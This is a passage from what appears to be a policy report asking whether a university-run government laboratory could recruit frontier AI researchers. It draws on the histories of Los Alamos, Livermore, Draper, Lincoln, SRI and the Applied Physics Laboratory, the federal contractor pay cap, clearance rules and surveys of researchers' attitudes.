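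The committee, however, attributed the problems to NNSA's relationship with all three laboratories, which it thought was becoming dysfunctional. Scientists were spending more and more time on matters such as getting permission to work at home, buy office supplies or bring in visitors who had no clearance. Sandia had many of the same problems with no change of contract, so the committee concluded that the new contracts had not caused them.

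This comparison is persuasive about the paperwork, which came largely from the government. It is less persuasive against the complaint that managers made worse scientific decisions to earn a larger fee. The committee asked several times for examples of this and received none. Staff may have kept quiet for fear of repercussions, though the committee did hear candid criticism on other subjects. Even if a manager did cancel an experiment to earn a larger fee, there would rarely be a document giving that as the reason. The committee's failure to find evidence of bias therefore doesn't show that there was none, and the committee itself warned that science could deteriorate if the incentive fee became too high.

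The committee also accepted part of the critics' case. It agreed that the new contracts had left less money for science and engineering, and that the uncertainty of the competition, the abrupt change in benefits and Livermore's job cuts had harmed staff. Even so, it found people at all three laboratories highly motivated and enthusiastic about their work.

Morale at Los Alamos was already poor before LANS took over. In February 2006 Brad Holian, a physicist there, told APS News (2006) that it had recently been extremely low. Rhon Keinig, who had just retired after 25 years, thought the upper management, who worked for the university, had been "totally incompetent" and were destroying the laboratory's scientific base. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, told Lucibella and Levine that its governance was already broken when he left and had got worse since. He blamed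 excessive security, the creation of NNSA, and the decision to hire a for-profit operator.

Staff gave mixed reports six months after the handover. One physicist told APS News that the research environment was about the same, with more managers. He said he would not seriously consider joining the laboratory if he were young, because it was "a different place than it was a decade ago". The university had run the laboratory alone for most of that decade, so the decline began before LANS took over, though LANS may have made it worse.

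There were also signs of scientific health, mostly reported by managers. Wallace said that spending on basic and energy science at Los Alamos had grown from about $160 million a year in 2006 to $250 million. Livermore's chief research officer, Tomás Díaz de la Rubia, pointed out that in 2009 the laboratory won more R&D 100 awards for new technologies than ever before. Awards often recognise work done years earlier, so these are weak evidence of the new contract's effects. A senior scientist at Los Alamos told the National Academies that its postdoctoral researchers were getting better, judging by their publications and citations. That is more relevant to whether good young scientists still wanted to come, but the National Academies' study did not include the data.

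### From job cuts to a hiring surge

Los Alamos lost another large group of employees in 2012, after its budget fell 16 per cent from its 2011 level. According to Physics Today's *LANL sheds 557 employees*, 557 of its 7,600 permanent staff took voluntary severance. That was about 7 per cent of the staff, nearly twice the usual attrition for a whole year. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *LANL Releases Voluntary Separation Program Results* shows that 152 of those who left worked in research and development and 258 in professional fields such as finance and information technology.

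The industrial partners did not bring stability either. The University of New Mexico (2016) reported that federal inspectors had found significant shortcomings in management, operations and safety, and that NNSA had told Los Alamos it would open the contract to bids again.

Staffing then recovered quickly as the government began modernising its nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the directors of the three laboratories described a hiring surge in early 2024. Los Alamos had added a net 5,000 people in five years, nearly all of that time under Triad. Its hiring peaked at 2,500 in 2023, and it expected to return to about 800 a year. Its director, Thom Mason, said that attrition was back to its historical rate.

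Triad is a nonprofit and two of its three members are universities, but its academic character probably doesn't explain the growth, because laboratories run by companies grew too. Livermore added more than 3,000 people over five years under LLNS, the company that had run it since 2007, whose members include Bechtel and other commercial firms. Sandia, which is also run by a company, grew as well. Its attrition had also returned to normal, although a disproportionate number of people were leaving after three to seven years.

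The directors' explanations had little to do with who held the contracts. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said NNSA had let the laboratories raise pay mid-year for the first time and had increased their promotion budgets. A downturn in the technology industry had also reduced competition for staff in the Bay Area. Mason worried about housing and schools around Los Alamos, and Sandia's director mentioned rents in Livermore, crime in Albuquerque and health care.

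None of the directors gave an attrition rate as a percentage, and public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner still.

### Name, benefits or disruption?

The handovers were a weak test of how much the university's name mattered to staff, because the laboratories remained associated with it. Holian said that many Los Alamos employees were generally pleased when the university's team beat one led by Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas. Some might have left if it had lost. But the university stopped being their employer, and no mass departure followed. Working for the university itself seems to have mattered less to existing staff than the university's supporters had feared.

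The effect of the pension is harder to isolate because NNSA required the new operators to protect it. Retirement records could help. If many employees old enough to draw a university pension left just before each handover while younger colleagues stayed, the pension would be the likely reason. If scientists of all ages left at a higher rate for years afterwards, but those at Sandia did not, the change of employer or the new management would be a more plausible reason. The published figures don't separate staff by age or give departures by month.

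There is better evidence that disruption, and especially lost money, affected staff. Livermore's staff fell by more than a fifth when the lab faced the cost of a new contract and a budget cut by Congress at the same time. Los Alamos changed operators again in 2018, when budgets were rising, and its staff grew by thousands.

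## What happened where other universities gave up or kept military laboratories?

The University of California never left its weapons laboratories altogether, but MIT and Stanford each separated from a large laboratory that worked for the military in the early 1970s, after protests against the Vietnam War. MIT kept a second military laboratory through the protests, and Johns Hopkins University still runs one of its own.

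### MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineer, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. It specialised in inertial guidance, which calculates a vehicle's position from onboard measurements of its acceleration and rotation, so there is no outside signal for an enemy to jam. Its engineers designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon nuclear missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. At the height of Apollo it had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts, according to *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), the laboratory's own anniversary history. Hoag had represented the laboratory on MIT's review panel, and O'Connor had helped plan its separation from the university.

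On 4 March 1969 students and professors at MIT stopped work to protest against military research. Their main target was the Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads aimed at different places. They thought this would speed up the arms race. In April a group of them asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on all weapons research. Many of the activists wanted MIT to keep its laboratories and turn them to peaceful work.

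Johnson refused the moratorium and appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school. Its members included students, professors and people from the laboratories. While the panel worked, MIT accepted no new classified projects. Draper called the investigation an "inquisition", according to the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, whom Morgan and colleagues quote.

The Pounds panel reported that autumn, after 20 formal meetings. It assumed that MIT would keep its laboratories, and recommended a better balance between military and civilian research, closer educational ties with the campus, and fewer barriers from classification and clearances. It also recommended a standing committee to advise Johnson on reducing weapons work. The University of California's Zinner Committee reached a similar conclusion about Los Alamos and Livermore a few months later.

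The executive committee of MIT's governing board then adopted a stricter rule. MIT would take on no new obligations to design or develop weapons systems for operational use, though it could still work on technology with defence applications. In October, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson had told the faculty that MIT would not renew the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. Johnson also warned that if MIT could not find enough money to change the laboratories' work, it might have to cut ties with them completely. Draper challenged the new policy and retired as director, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). He told the New York Times that MIT had fired him.

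Johnson gave the laboratories a year to show that they could serve their sponsors under the new rule. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed every research proposal. The most important one was for the guidance system of the Navy's next missile, Trident I. MIT delayed it because of doubts that it would meet the new standard.

Meanwhile, demonstrators blocked the way to Johnson's office and tried to close the laboratory, and police cleared the streets. The militants had little support on campus, according to Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon*, and the faculty gave Johnson a standing ovation when he promised to call in the authorities against violence. When he announced in May 1970 that MIT would give up the laboratory, he was therefore not simply giving in to the militants. He said the decision rested heavily on the rule of the previous October,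 according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. The laboratory's main military customer wanted the kind of work the rule prohibited.

### What became of Draper Laboratory

The separation took three years. A planning group considered selling the laboratory to its employees or to a large defence contractor, but chose an independent nonprofit corporation, which became the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory on 1 July 1973. Employees kept all their benefits and could still use MIT's libraries, medical department and sports facilities. The government agreed to transfer its contracts to the new corporation. The key government official was John Foster, a former director of Livermore who then ran research at the Pentagon and later joined Draper's board.

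The laboratory kept working on nuclear weapons after it left MIT. In 1971, while it was still a division of MIT, the Navy had put it in charge of designing the Trident I guidance system, less than two years after MIT ruled out new work of this kind. The laboratory later designed the guidance for Trident II and the measuring instruments that guided the Air Force's MX missile. The MX could carry up to ten warheads, and the 1969 protests had been about missiles with multiple warheads.

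The laboratory's work may even have shifted towards weapons. NASA projects made up more than half of it in 1969, but by 1980 nuclear guidance dominated the laboratory's priorities, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. Much of this change would probably have happened anyway, because Apollo had ended. But MIT no longer had a committee that could hold up a missile proposal or press for civilian work instead. However, a Draper official said in 1980 that the laboratory's focus had stayed basically unchanged since the separation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Endurance Marks Draper Lab Protests*.

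There is little sign that recruitment suffered. Draper grew through the 1970s and had slightly over 2,000 full-time employees in 1988, about as many as during Apollo. Under an agreement made at the separation, MIT graduate students could still do research for their degrees at Draper, and 725 did so over the next 25 years. The laboratory regarded its students as a source of future staff.

These figures don't show whether Draper lost the people it most wanted to keep. Staff who disliked the separation also had few other places to go at first. MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972) describes a terrible job market for engineers and scientists. The number of employers recruiting on campus fell from 286 to 216 in a year. Job listings for alumni fell by a quarter, while the number of alumni looking for a job rose by a third. A laboratory that separated from its university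 during a hiring boom might lose more people.

MIT gave up its say over the laboratory's contracts, but people at MIT continued to work with it. A group called Ailanthus began demonstrating outside the laboratory in 1973 and was still doing so in 1980, when its members spent more than a week in jail for blocking an entrance. In 1983 campaigners put a proposal on the ballot to make Cambridge a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's work in the city. MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly opposed the proposal, as did a well-funded campaign, and voters rejected it by 60 per cent to 40. Activists in 1969 could put their demands to a university president who had power over the laboratory, but by 1983 they had to persuade a city.

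### Why MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory

MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory at Hanscom Air Force Base in Lexington in 1951 to develop an air defence system for the United States. MIT manages it for the Department of Defense as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the same legal category as Los Alamos and Livermore. The 1969 demand for a moratorium would have applied to Lincoln too. The Pounds panel reviewed Lincoln along with the Instrumentation Laboratory, and the Sheehan committee vetted Lincoln's proposals. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's work complied with the new rule.

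The rule depended on how close a project was to a finished weapon, so Lincoln could meet it while working almost entirely for the military. In 1986 Gray asked a committee on military research to pay special attention to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme. The committee found that the programme paid for a "minor fraction" of research on campus but a "major fraction" of Lincoln's work, according to MIT News. MIT kept the laboratory. When about 150 people protested against MIT's military research that year, most students seemed to ignore them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *150 Protest Military Research at MIT*.

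Two differences could explain why Lincoln was easier to accept than the Instrumentation Laboratory. Lincoln was on a military base, while the Instrumentation Laboratory occupied fourteen buildings in Cambridge, close enough to campus that students could easily march to the door. Lincoln also developed technology that was further from deployment. Because the laboratories differed in both ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. MIT's stated reason for treating them differently was the kind of work they did. Distance probably helped too, because a student could spend years at MIT without seeing Lincoln.

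A separate site also made it easier to keep secrecy off the campus, because professors could do classified work elsewhere. Johnson recalled being surprised, in his early days at MIT, to find that some students' theses were classified. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a faculty report on openness and secrecy, recommended that MIT do no classified research on campus and require no student to have a security clearance for a thesis. Such a rule protects teaching and publication, but it gives the campus no influence over what the laboratory builds.

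Draper and Lincoln both lost staff after the Cold War, so comparing them helps show how separation from MIT affected Draper. Lincoln's 1990s figures come from MIT News' *New layoffs to affect Lincoln Labs* and an earlier MIT News report. The percentages are calculated from the staff numbers.

| | Draper, separated in 1973 | Lincoln, kept by MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the cuts | Slightly over 2,000 (1988) | 2,800 (around 1990) |
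| Staff after the cuts | 1,104 (1995) | About 2,360 (1994) |
| Fall | About 45% | About 16% |

Lincoln's losses show that a university laboratory was not safe from cuts in defence spending. Draper lost a much larger share of its staff, apparently mainly because it depended heavily on Trident II, whose development was ending. A new federal law also made it harder for agencies to give Draper contracts without competition. Lincoln's standing relationship with its sponsor, as an FFRDC, gave it some protection. The Instrumentation Laboratory had not been an FFRDC either, so Draper did not lose that protection by leaving MIT.

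Both laboratories have grown since then, but Lincoln has grown far more. The encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* reports a staff of 4,500 and a budget of $1 billion in fiscal 2024. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's undated page *Draper Lab, Massachusetts* reports a staff of around 1,400. The difference is weak evidence of whether scientists prefer a university employer, because the government decides how much work to give each laboratory.

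### Stanford Research Institute

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 as a nonprofit to do research for businesses in the region. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, describes how SRI came to depend on the military instead. Commercial clients did not pay enough, and the university had to advance it about $600,000. A new director sought defence contracts, and within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million. By 1965 government contracts brought in 82 per cent of revenue, and 78 per cent of that was military, so the armed forces supplied nearly two thirds of SRI's income. In 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with 1,000 faculty members at the university.

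SRI's contracts included studies of chemical weapons, land reform in Vietnam and the surveillance of insurgents in Thailand. In April 1969 a coalition of antiwar groups demanded that Stanford end all classified research, as well as research on chemical warfare and counterinsurgency, at both the university and SRI. Students occupied one of the university's electronics laboratories for nine days to press these demands.

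Most members of a committee of professors and students on SRI's future recommended selling SRI to itself, on condition that it stayed out of chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Two student members, Bauer and Cleaver, wrote a minority report that called for Stanford to take control of SRI and turn it to more socially useful work, because a sale would not change the research. A news analysis in the student newspaper, listed in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, reported a "clear consensus" among students and faculty that Stanford should not sell.

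In May the trustees decided to separate from SRI without imposing any restrictions. They argued that special limits would cripple a first-rate research organisation, and that absorbing SRI would commit Stanford to contract research on a scale foreign to a university. In a poll, SRI's staff had shown little sympathy for any limits on their contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. The academic senate met the activists' other main demand by effectively banning classified research from the campus.

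The terms of the sale, which the trustees presented in January 1970, were generous to SRI. It would pay Stanford 1 per cent of its gross operating revenue until it had paid $25 million. That revenue was $58 million in 1969, so the first payments would have been about $580,000 a year, and paying the full amount at that rate would have taken 43 years. Cornell was having more trouble selling its Aeronautical Laboratory to a private company at the time. Time reported that New York's attorney general had sued to stop the sale.

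SRI gained military work from Stanford's campus ban. One of the university's electronics laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Another six went into business for themselves. The gain was small for an organisation that held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, and it doesn't show how much military work SRI did over the following decade. But the ban moved some classified research a few miles away without ending it. SRI had no trouble finding people in this case, because the ban led Stanford staff to move there.

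As at MIT, independence did not immediately end the ties or the protests. SRI continued to use Stanford's computer centre, and in February 1971 activists published an open letter accusing it of doing war research there, according to A3M Reunion. SRI had already arranged to close its account the day after the letter was published. Students could still object to SRI's use of Stanford's computer, but the trustees no longer had authority over the rest of its research. Leslie writes that the campus had by then responded to the separation with "a collective sigh of relief".

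### Johns Hopkins and its Applied Physics Laboratory

Johns Hopkins University has run the Applied Physics Laboratory since 1942, when the government needed a fuze that would set off a shell as it passed close to an aircraft. The laboratory later worked mainly for the Navy. In a review of the year to June 1969, its director, Gibson, reported that three navigation satellites it had built for the Navy had together operated for more than seven years. The Navy had wanted such satellites so that its Polaris submarines could fix their positions accurately enough to aim their missiles.

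The laboratory therefore contributed to the same nuclear missile system as MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, but protest at Johns Hopkins never led to its separation from the university. The satellites would have been a borderline case under MIT's rule, because they were not weapons, but the Navy had them in service and a nuclear missile depended on them.

The laboratory has some of the features that may have protected Lincoln. It has always been well away from the university's main campus in Baltimore, first in Silver Spring, near Washington, and then in the Maryland countryside between the two cities. Most of its employees are full-time laboratory staff who do not teach, so students and professors have less day-to-day contact with it. This separation may explain why Johns Hopkins kept the laboratory, but so might the university's politics, its finances or the mix of military and space research.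 The case shows that a university can keep a large military laboratory for more than eighty years, but it provides little evidence about which arrangement made that possible.

### Did giving up a laboratory change its work?

At both MIT and Stanford, the most committed activists wanted the university to keep its laboratory and change the work it did. Both universities separated from their laboratories instead, so they were no longer responsible for the work but also lost whatever power they had to redirect it. Opponents at the University of California, by contrast, mostly asked it to stop managing its weapons laboratories. MIT's example suggests that leaving does keep a university out of weapons work, but neither separation gives much reason to think that leaving reduces the number or power of the weapons.

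The two cases support an argument the University of California's defenders often made, that somebody else would do the work if the university left. At Draper, largely the same people continued the work in the same city. The cases also weaken Charles Schwartz's claim that a university's reputation helps a laboratory win approval for its weapons, because the Navy and the Air Force gave Draper some of their most important missile work after MIT had decided to leave. Schwartz could reply that the laboratory had built its reputation during four decades at MIT and still had MIT students in its building. A contractor with no academic past might have found it harder to win approval.

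The effects on staff resembled those at Los Alamos and Livermore after 2006. Draper's employees kept their benefits, projects and colleagues, and the laboratory continued to operate. SRI's employees wanted it to separate from Stanford. These examples suggest that engineers who already work at a laboratory care more about their projects and terms of employment than about the university's name. They are weaker evidence about physicists choosing their first job. Draper also still offered MIT graduate students a route to its projects, so it kept one of the main recruitment advantages that a university connection can bring.

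### How close were these laboratories to nuclear weapons design?

None of the four laboratories had the job of designing nuclear warheads. SRI's work came closest, because in the 1950s it helped test and evaluate nuclear weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, but this was one of its many contract areas. Draper's work was as necessary to a nuclear attack as the warhead, and its critics, like Livermore's, complained that technical improvements were driving the arms race. In the mid-1970s the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed Livermore and Los Alamos among the counterparts of research centres such as Lincoln.

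Livermore and Los Alamos were far from the main campuses, employed their own staff and kept classified work off university grounds. These features may have made Lincoln and the Applied Physics Laboratory acceptable, but Livermore and Los Alamos still caused decades of dispute. Distance and separate staff were evidently not enough when a laboratory's main product was nuclear weapons. MIT's rule would have excluded this work altogether, since both laboratories designed warheads for operational use. The University of California never adopted such a rule, and could not have kept the contracts if it had.

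Draper and SRI could also find other customers more easily than the nuclear weapons laboratories could. Draper had worked for NASA and SRI for private companies, so both could conceivably have converted to civilian work, though Johnson doubted that MIT could find the money. Only the federal government could pay for warheads, and the laboratories that designed them had to work with materials and secrets that no commercial customer could use.

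MIT and Stanford owned their laboratories and could therefore turn them into independent corporations, but the government owned Los Alamos and Livermore. If the University of California had left, the Department of Energy could still have hired an independent nonprofit, as its advisers suggested in 1979. That arrangement worked for Draper, which had 2,000 people and a loyal customer, but Los Alamos and Livermore were each more than three times that size by 1980.

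## Would AI researchers join a laboratory run by a university?

A physicist who wanted to work on nuclear weapons in 1980 had to work for the government or one of its contractors, but someone who wants to build frontier AI today can join a company that already has the computers, colleagues and money. The weapons laboratories' recruitment record suggests that the research, facilities and benefits drew scientists more than the university's name did, and a university running an AI laboratory would have to compete with companies on all three.

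### Where AI researchers work now

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada still go to companies, but the share has fallen since 2022. The table is based on counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by a Stanford University institute. The table leaves out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.

| First employer | 2022 | 2024 |
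|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. This might mean that more young researchers now want to work for a university, which would help a university-run laboratory. But it might mean that companies had too few openings, since the number of graduates rose by 22 per cent and the number going to industry by only 3 per cent. Academic posts also usually let people choose their own research problems, and a government laboratory with a fixed mission might not.

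Only nine of these graduates went into government in 2024. Even if a new laboratory hired ten times that many each year, it would take years to build a large staff this way, and the laboratory would need experienced people before new graduates.

The companies' biggest advantage is the work they offer. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced over 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025. Companies also account for most of the largest models, and the computing power used to train models has kept rising. A university can't match that computing power from its own budget. A government laboratory could if Congress paid for the computers, but the attraction would then be the government's equipment, which would be there whichever organisation held the contract.

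Companies have less of an advantage in openness than they used to. The United Nations University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as training code and dataset size for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Researchers at these companies already accept a good deal of secrecy, so a government laboratory's restrictions on publishing would deter them less than they would deter professors, at least if the laboratory did not also require a security clearance.

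### The federal ceiling on pay

The White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview* describes the federal ceiling on contractor pay as a limit on reimbursement. A contractor that runs a government laboratory can therefore pay its staff more than the ceiling, but it has to cover the excess itself.

Congress set this ceiling at $487,000 a year in December 2013 and tied it to the growth of labour costs. It rose to $646,000 for 2024 and $671,000 for 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). In *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, Shire and Buchanan (2026) applied the same formula and got $695,000 for 2026. They are consultants to government contractors, so their figure is not official, but the formula is simple to apply.

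The ceiling applies to bonuses and deferred pay as well as salary. Pay below the ceiling must still be reasonable for the person's job, experience and market, so a laboratory couldn't pay every researcher $695,000 and charge it all to the government.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* does allow the head of an agency to make "narrowly targeted exceptions" for scientists, engineers and other specialists if the agency would otherwise lose access to skills it needs. AI researchers seem to be the kind of specialists Congress had in mind, and the law doesn't limit the number of exceptions.

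However, the government's budget director must tell six congressional committees each year how many contractor employees hold excepted positions, what each of them does, and how much taxpayers' money each receives. An Energy Secretary could legally agree to reimburse a salary of $3 million, but would then have to defend it to the committees that approve the department's budget.

The ceiling would apply to any contractor, but a university might add its own rules. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is the best current example, because the University of California still employs the staff there directly. The laboratory's *Advance Understandings on Human Resources*, an appendix to the university's contract with DOE, puts the staff under the university's personnel policies. The university needs DOE's advance approval for any change to those policies that would raise costs.

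When DOE reviews a proposed salary at Berkeley Lab, it considers market data, the federal ceiling, and how the salary compares with those at lower levels. A laboratory that paid a few AI researchers several times as much as everyone else could have trouble with the last test. The appendix also provides for performance awards of up to 0.2 per cent of total salaries. For 200 researchers who each earned $695,000, that would come to $278,000, or $1,390 per person, which a company trying to keep a valued researcher could easily exceed.

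### Could the management fee cover the gap?

Suppose a laboratory wants to hire 200 senior researchers, and the government reimburses the operator for each researcher's pay up to the 2026 ceiling of $695,000, with no exceptions. The table shows how much the operator would need from other funds each year to match three levels of company pay. These levels are assumptions chosen to show how the gap grows, not estimates of actual pay.

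| Assumed company pay | Gap per researcher | Gap for 200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $305,000 | $61 million |
| $2 million | $1,305,000 | $261 million |
| $5 million | $4,305,000 | $861 million |

The operator's obvious source of money is its management fee. After the handovers, the fee rose from less than $10 million a year at each laboratory to about $60 million at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore.

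If the operator spent the whole $60 million on the 200 researchers, it could pay each of them $995,000. With $40 million it could pay $895,000, and with $10 million, $745,000. A fee on the Los Alamos scale would therefore nearly close the pay gap if companies paid $1 million, but would cover less than a quarter of it if they paid $2 million.

No operator would spend its whole fee this way, because the fee also has to cover costs and risks that the government does not reimburse, and commercial partners expect a profit.

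The operator of a frontier AI laboratory might earn a larger fee, because computers would make the laboratory's budget much bigger. The National Academies reported that DOE gave Los Alamos $1.681 billion for activities involving science and engineering in fiscal 2010, and the $60 million fee there was about 3.6 per cent of that. At that rate, a laboratory would need a budget of about $7.3 billion to generate a fee of $261 million. But most of the extra money would probably go on chips and electricity, and DOE would have little reason to pay a manager 3.6 per cent for buying them. According to *DOE Management and Operating Contracts*, contracts of this kind typically reimburse the contractor's costs and add an incentive fee. If the laboratory performed badly, the operator could therefore lose money it had promised to its staff.

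Exceptions to the ceiling would be a more reliable solution. The government would then pay the researchers' full salaries, and the operator could be a university, a nonprofit or a company. The gap of $261 million would be a small part of a budget of several billion dollars. Even salaries far above a professor's might cost less than leaving computers idle for lack of staff.

A laboratory might not have to match company pay in full. Many of the graduates who took academic jobs in 2024 could presumably have earned more elsewhere. If senior researchers who could earn $2 million at a company accepted $1 million, the yearly gap would fall from $261 million to $61 million. But the example also leaves out company shares, which a university can't offer and which may be worth far more in a few years.

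The gap would also vary with the market. A laboratory that opened during an AI boom would recruit in conditions more like those of 2000, when Los Alamos was struggling to keep its computer scientists, than those of early 2024, after a downturn in the technology industry.

### Citizenship and clearances

Higher pay would not help the laboratory hire people who could not get a security clearance. If classified work required American citizenship, as it generally did at the weapons laboratories, the rule would exclude a large share of the people trained in AI at American universities.

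American universities awarded about 6,000 PhDs in fields related to AI software in 2024, and 55 per cent of the graduates were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI's education data. At most about 2,700 of these graduates could have met a citizenship rule, and probably fewer, since some residents are not citizens. The nonresident share was similar among hardware PhD graduates, at 56 per cent, and higher among master's graduates in software-related fields, at 67 per cent.

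These broad categories include subjects such as applied mathematics, so most of these graduates will never train a frontier model. The narrower count of AI PhDs better shows how few people might be available. If 45 per cent of the 442 who took jobs in 2024 were US residents, all the companies, universities and government agencies in the United States and Canada would have been competing for about 200 people. This estimate is rough, because the percentage comes from the broader group and the 442 include graduates of Canadian universities.

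A laboratory could choose from many more citizens if it hired people with less education. In 2024, about 121,000 people earned bachelor's degrees in AI software-related fields, and 89 per cent of them were US residents. The laboratory could hire some of these graduates and pay for them to earn master's degrees, as Sandia did. That would help it fill engineering jobs and develop later generations of researchers, but would do little to fill the first 200 senior posts. The supply of graduates may also shrink, since enrolment in computer science at four-year universities fell by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

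Companies face a shortage of foreign talent too. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. A citizenship rule therefore puts a government laboratory at less of a disadvantage to companies, because they can't recruit as many newcomers from abroad as before. But companies will probably also bid more for the citizens the laboratory needs.

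A university could do little about any of this, because the government decides who gets a clearance and who keeps it. Under the Berkeley Lab contract, if DOE suspends an employee's clearance, the laboratory can move that person to a job that doesn't need one or grant leave on base pay until DOE reaches a final decision. This might reassure a researcher worried about losing a salary over a security dispute, but a company's contract could include the same clause.

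Waiting for a clearance might also set back AI researchers more than it did weapons designers. A weapons designer's knowledge stayed useful for decades, but an AI researcher who spent a year or two away from the main project could fall behind the field. Recruitment would therefore depend heavily on how much of the laboratory's work had to be secret.

### Whom researchers trusted

Pay and security clearances determine who could take a job at such a laboratory, but whether researchers would want one depends partly on what they think of the institutions that run and fund it.

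Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at two leading AI conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated their trust in five randomly chosen institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

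| Institution | Average trust among AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | Above 2.0 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations | Above 2.0 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations | 1.89 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| US military (rated by researchers working in the United States) | 0.73 |

American adults had given the US military a rating of 1.56 in a similar survey the year before, more than twice the researchers' rating. Researchers trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military, though they didn't trust either very much. They trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies.

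These ratings suggest that many researchers would be more comfortable with a scientific institution in charge than with the Pentagon. But a university with a government contract lacks the independence of a scientific association. If respondents had known how little say the University of California had over the weapons programme, they might have judged a university-run laboratory mainly by their view of the government department.

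Trust is also a poor guide to where researchers work. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the scientific bodies researchers trusted most played a relatively small part in developing AI. Most new AI PhDs went to companies, although companies as a group were not the most trusted. A researcher can believe that an international body would govern AI best and still take a job at Google for the computers and the pay.

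In the same survey, 84 per cent of researchers said that a high-level description of a paper's methods must always be shared, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. A majority, 59 per cent, supported review before publication for work that might do harm. Judging by these answers, a laboratory that kept its models secret but published its methods would offend far fewer researchers than one that classified everything. Researchers might still object if government security officers, rather than other scientists, reviewed their work.

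Researchers also cared about safety. In 2019, 68 per cent said that AI safety should have a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016, though the later survey defined safety differently. A laboratory whose main purpose was to make AI safe might therefore appeal to people who would refuse to build weapons. But many respondents who wanted the field to do more safety research may not have wanted to do it themselves.

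### Military work

Researchers objected much more strongly to some military uses of AI than to others. In the 2019 survey, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly.

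Fewer researchers would probably resign than said they would, because a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything. But losing even a tenth of its senior researchers could badly damage a laboratory, particularly if they left together.

People who worked in the AI industry seemed less hostile to the military than the headlines suggested. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title quotes respondents for and against working on a Pentagon contract.

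In a survey reported by CSET, 38 per cent of respondents were positive about AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 7 per cent were extremely negative. Respondents found interesting research and the chance to do good the most compelling reasons to take part, and weapons scientists had given researchers similar reasons for their own careers. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that a second survey found most technology professionals willing to work on the department's projects.

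The purpose of a project made a big difference here too. CSET reported that humanitarian projects such as monitoring wildfires were the most popular, and work meant to improve battlefield performance was the least popular. People who knew something about the department were also more willing to work with it, but that may be because those who already liked the military had taken more trouble to learn about it.

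The two surveys are compatible because their questions were different. Someone could welcome Pentagon money for fighting wildfires but resign over autonomous weapons. The samples also differed, since Zhang and colleagues surveyed published researchers in many countries, including academics, while CSET surveyed people in American industry. Neither sample was large enough to reveal much about the few hundred people who have built the most capable models. Both surveys are also several years old, and many people now working at AI companies had not yet joined those companies in 2019.

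Some staff acted on such views. In the best-known protest of that period, in the summer of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, which developed computer vision for the Department of Defense. Signing a petition against an employer is riskier than answering an anonymous survey, so it is stronger evidence of conviction. But the signatories had joined a company known for its search engine, and many probably never expected to help the military.

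People who joined a government laboratory would know who was paying for it. Those with strong objections would mostly stay away, so the staff might protest less than Google's did. Protest would be more likely if the laboratory hired people to work on safety or science and then moved towards weapons. The University of California's faculty reacted badly to a similar change when Los Alamos took on the manufacture of plutonium pits. A university operator that could not refuse the new work would struggle to keep staff who objected to it.

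### What might a university employer add?
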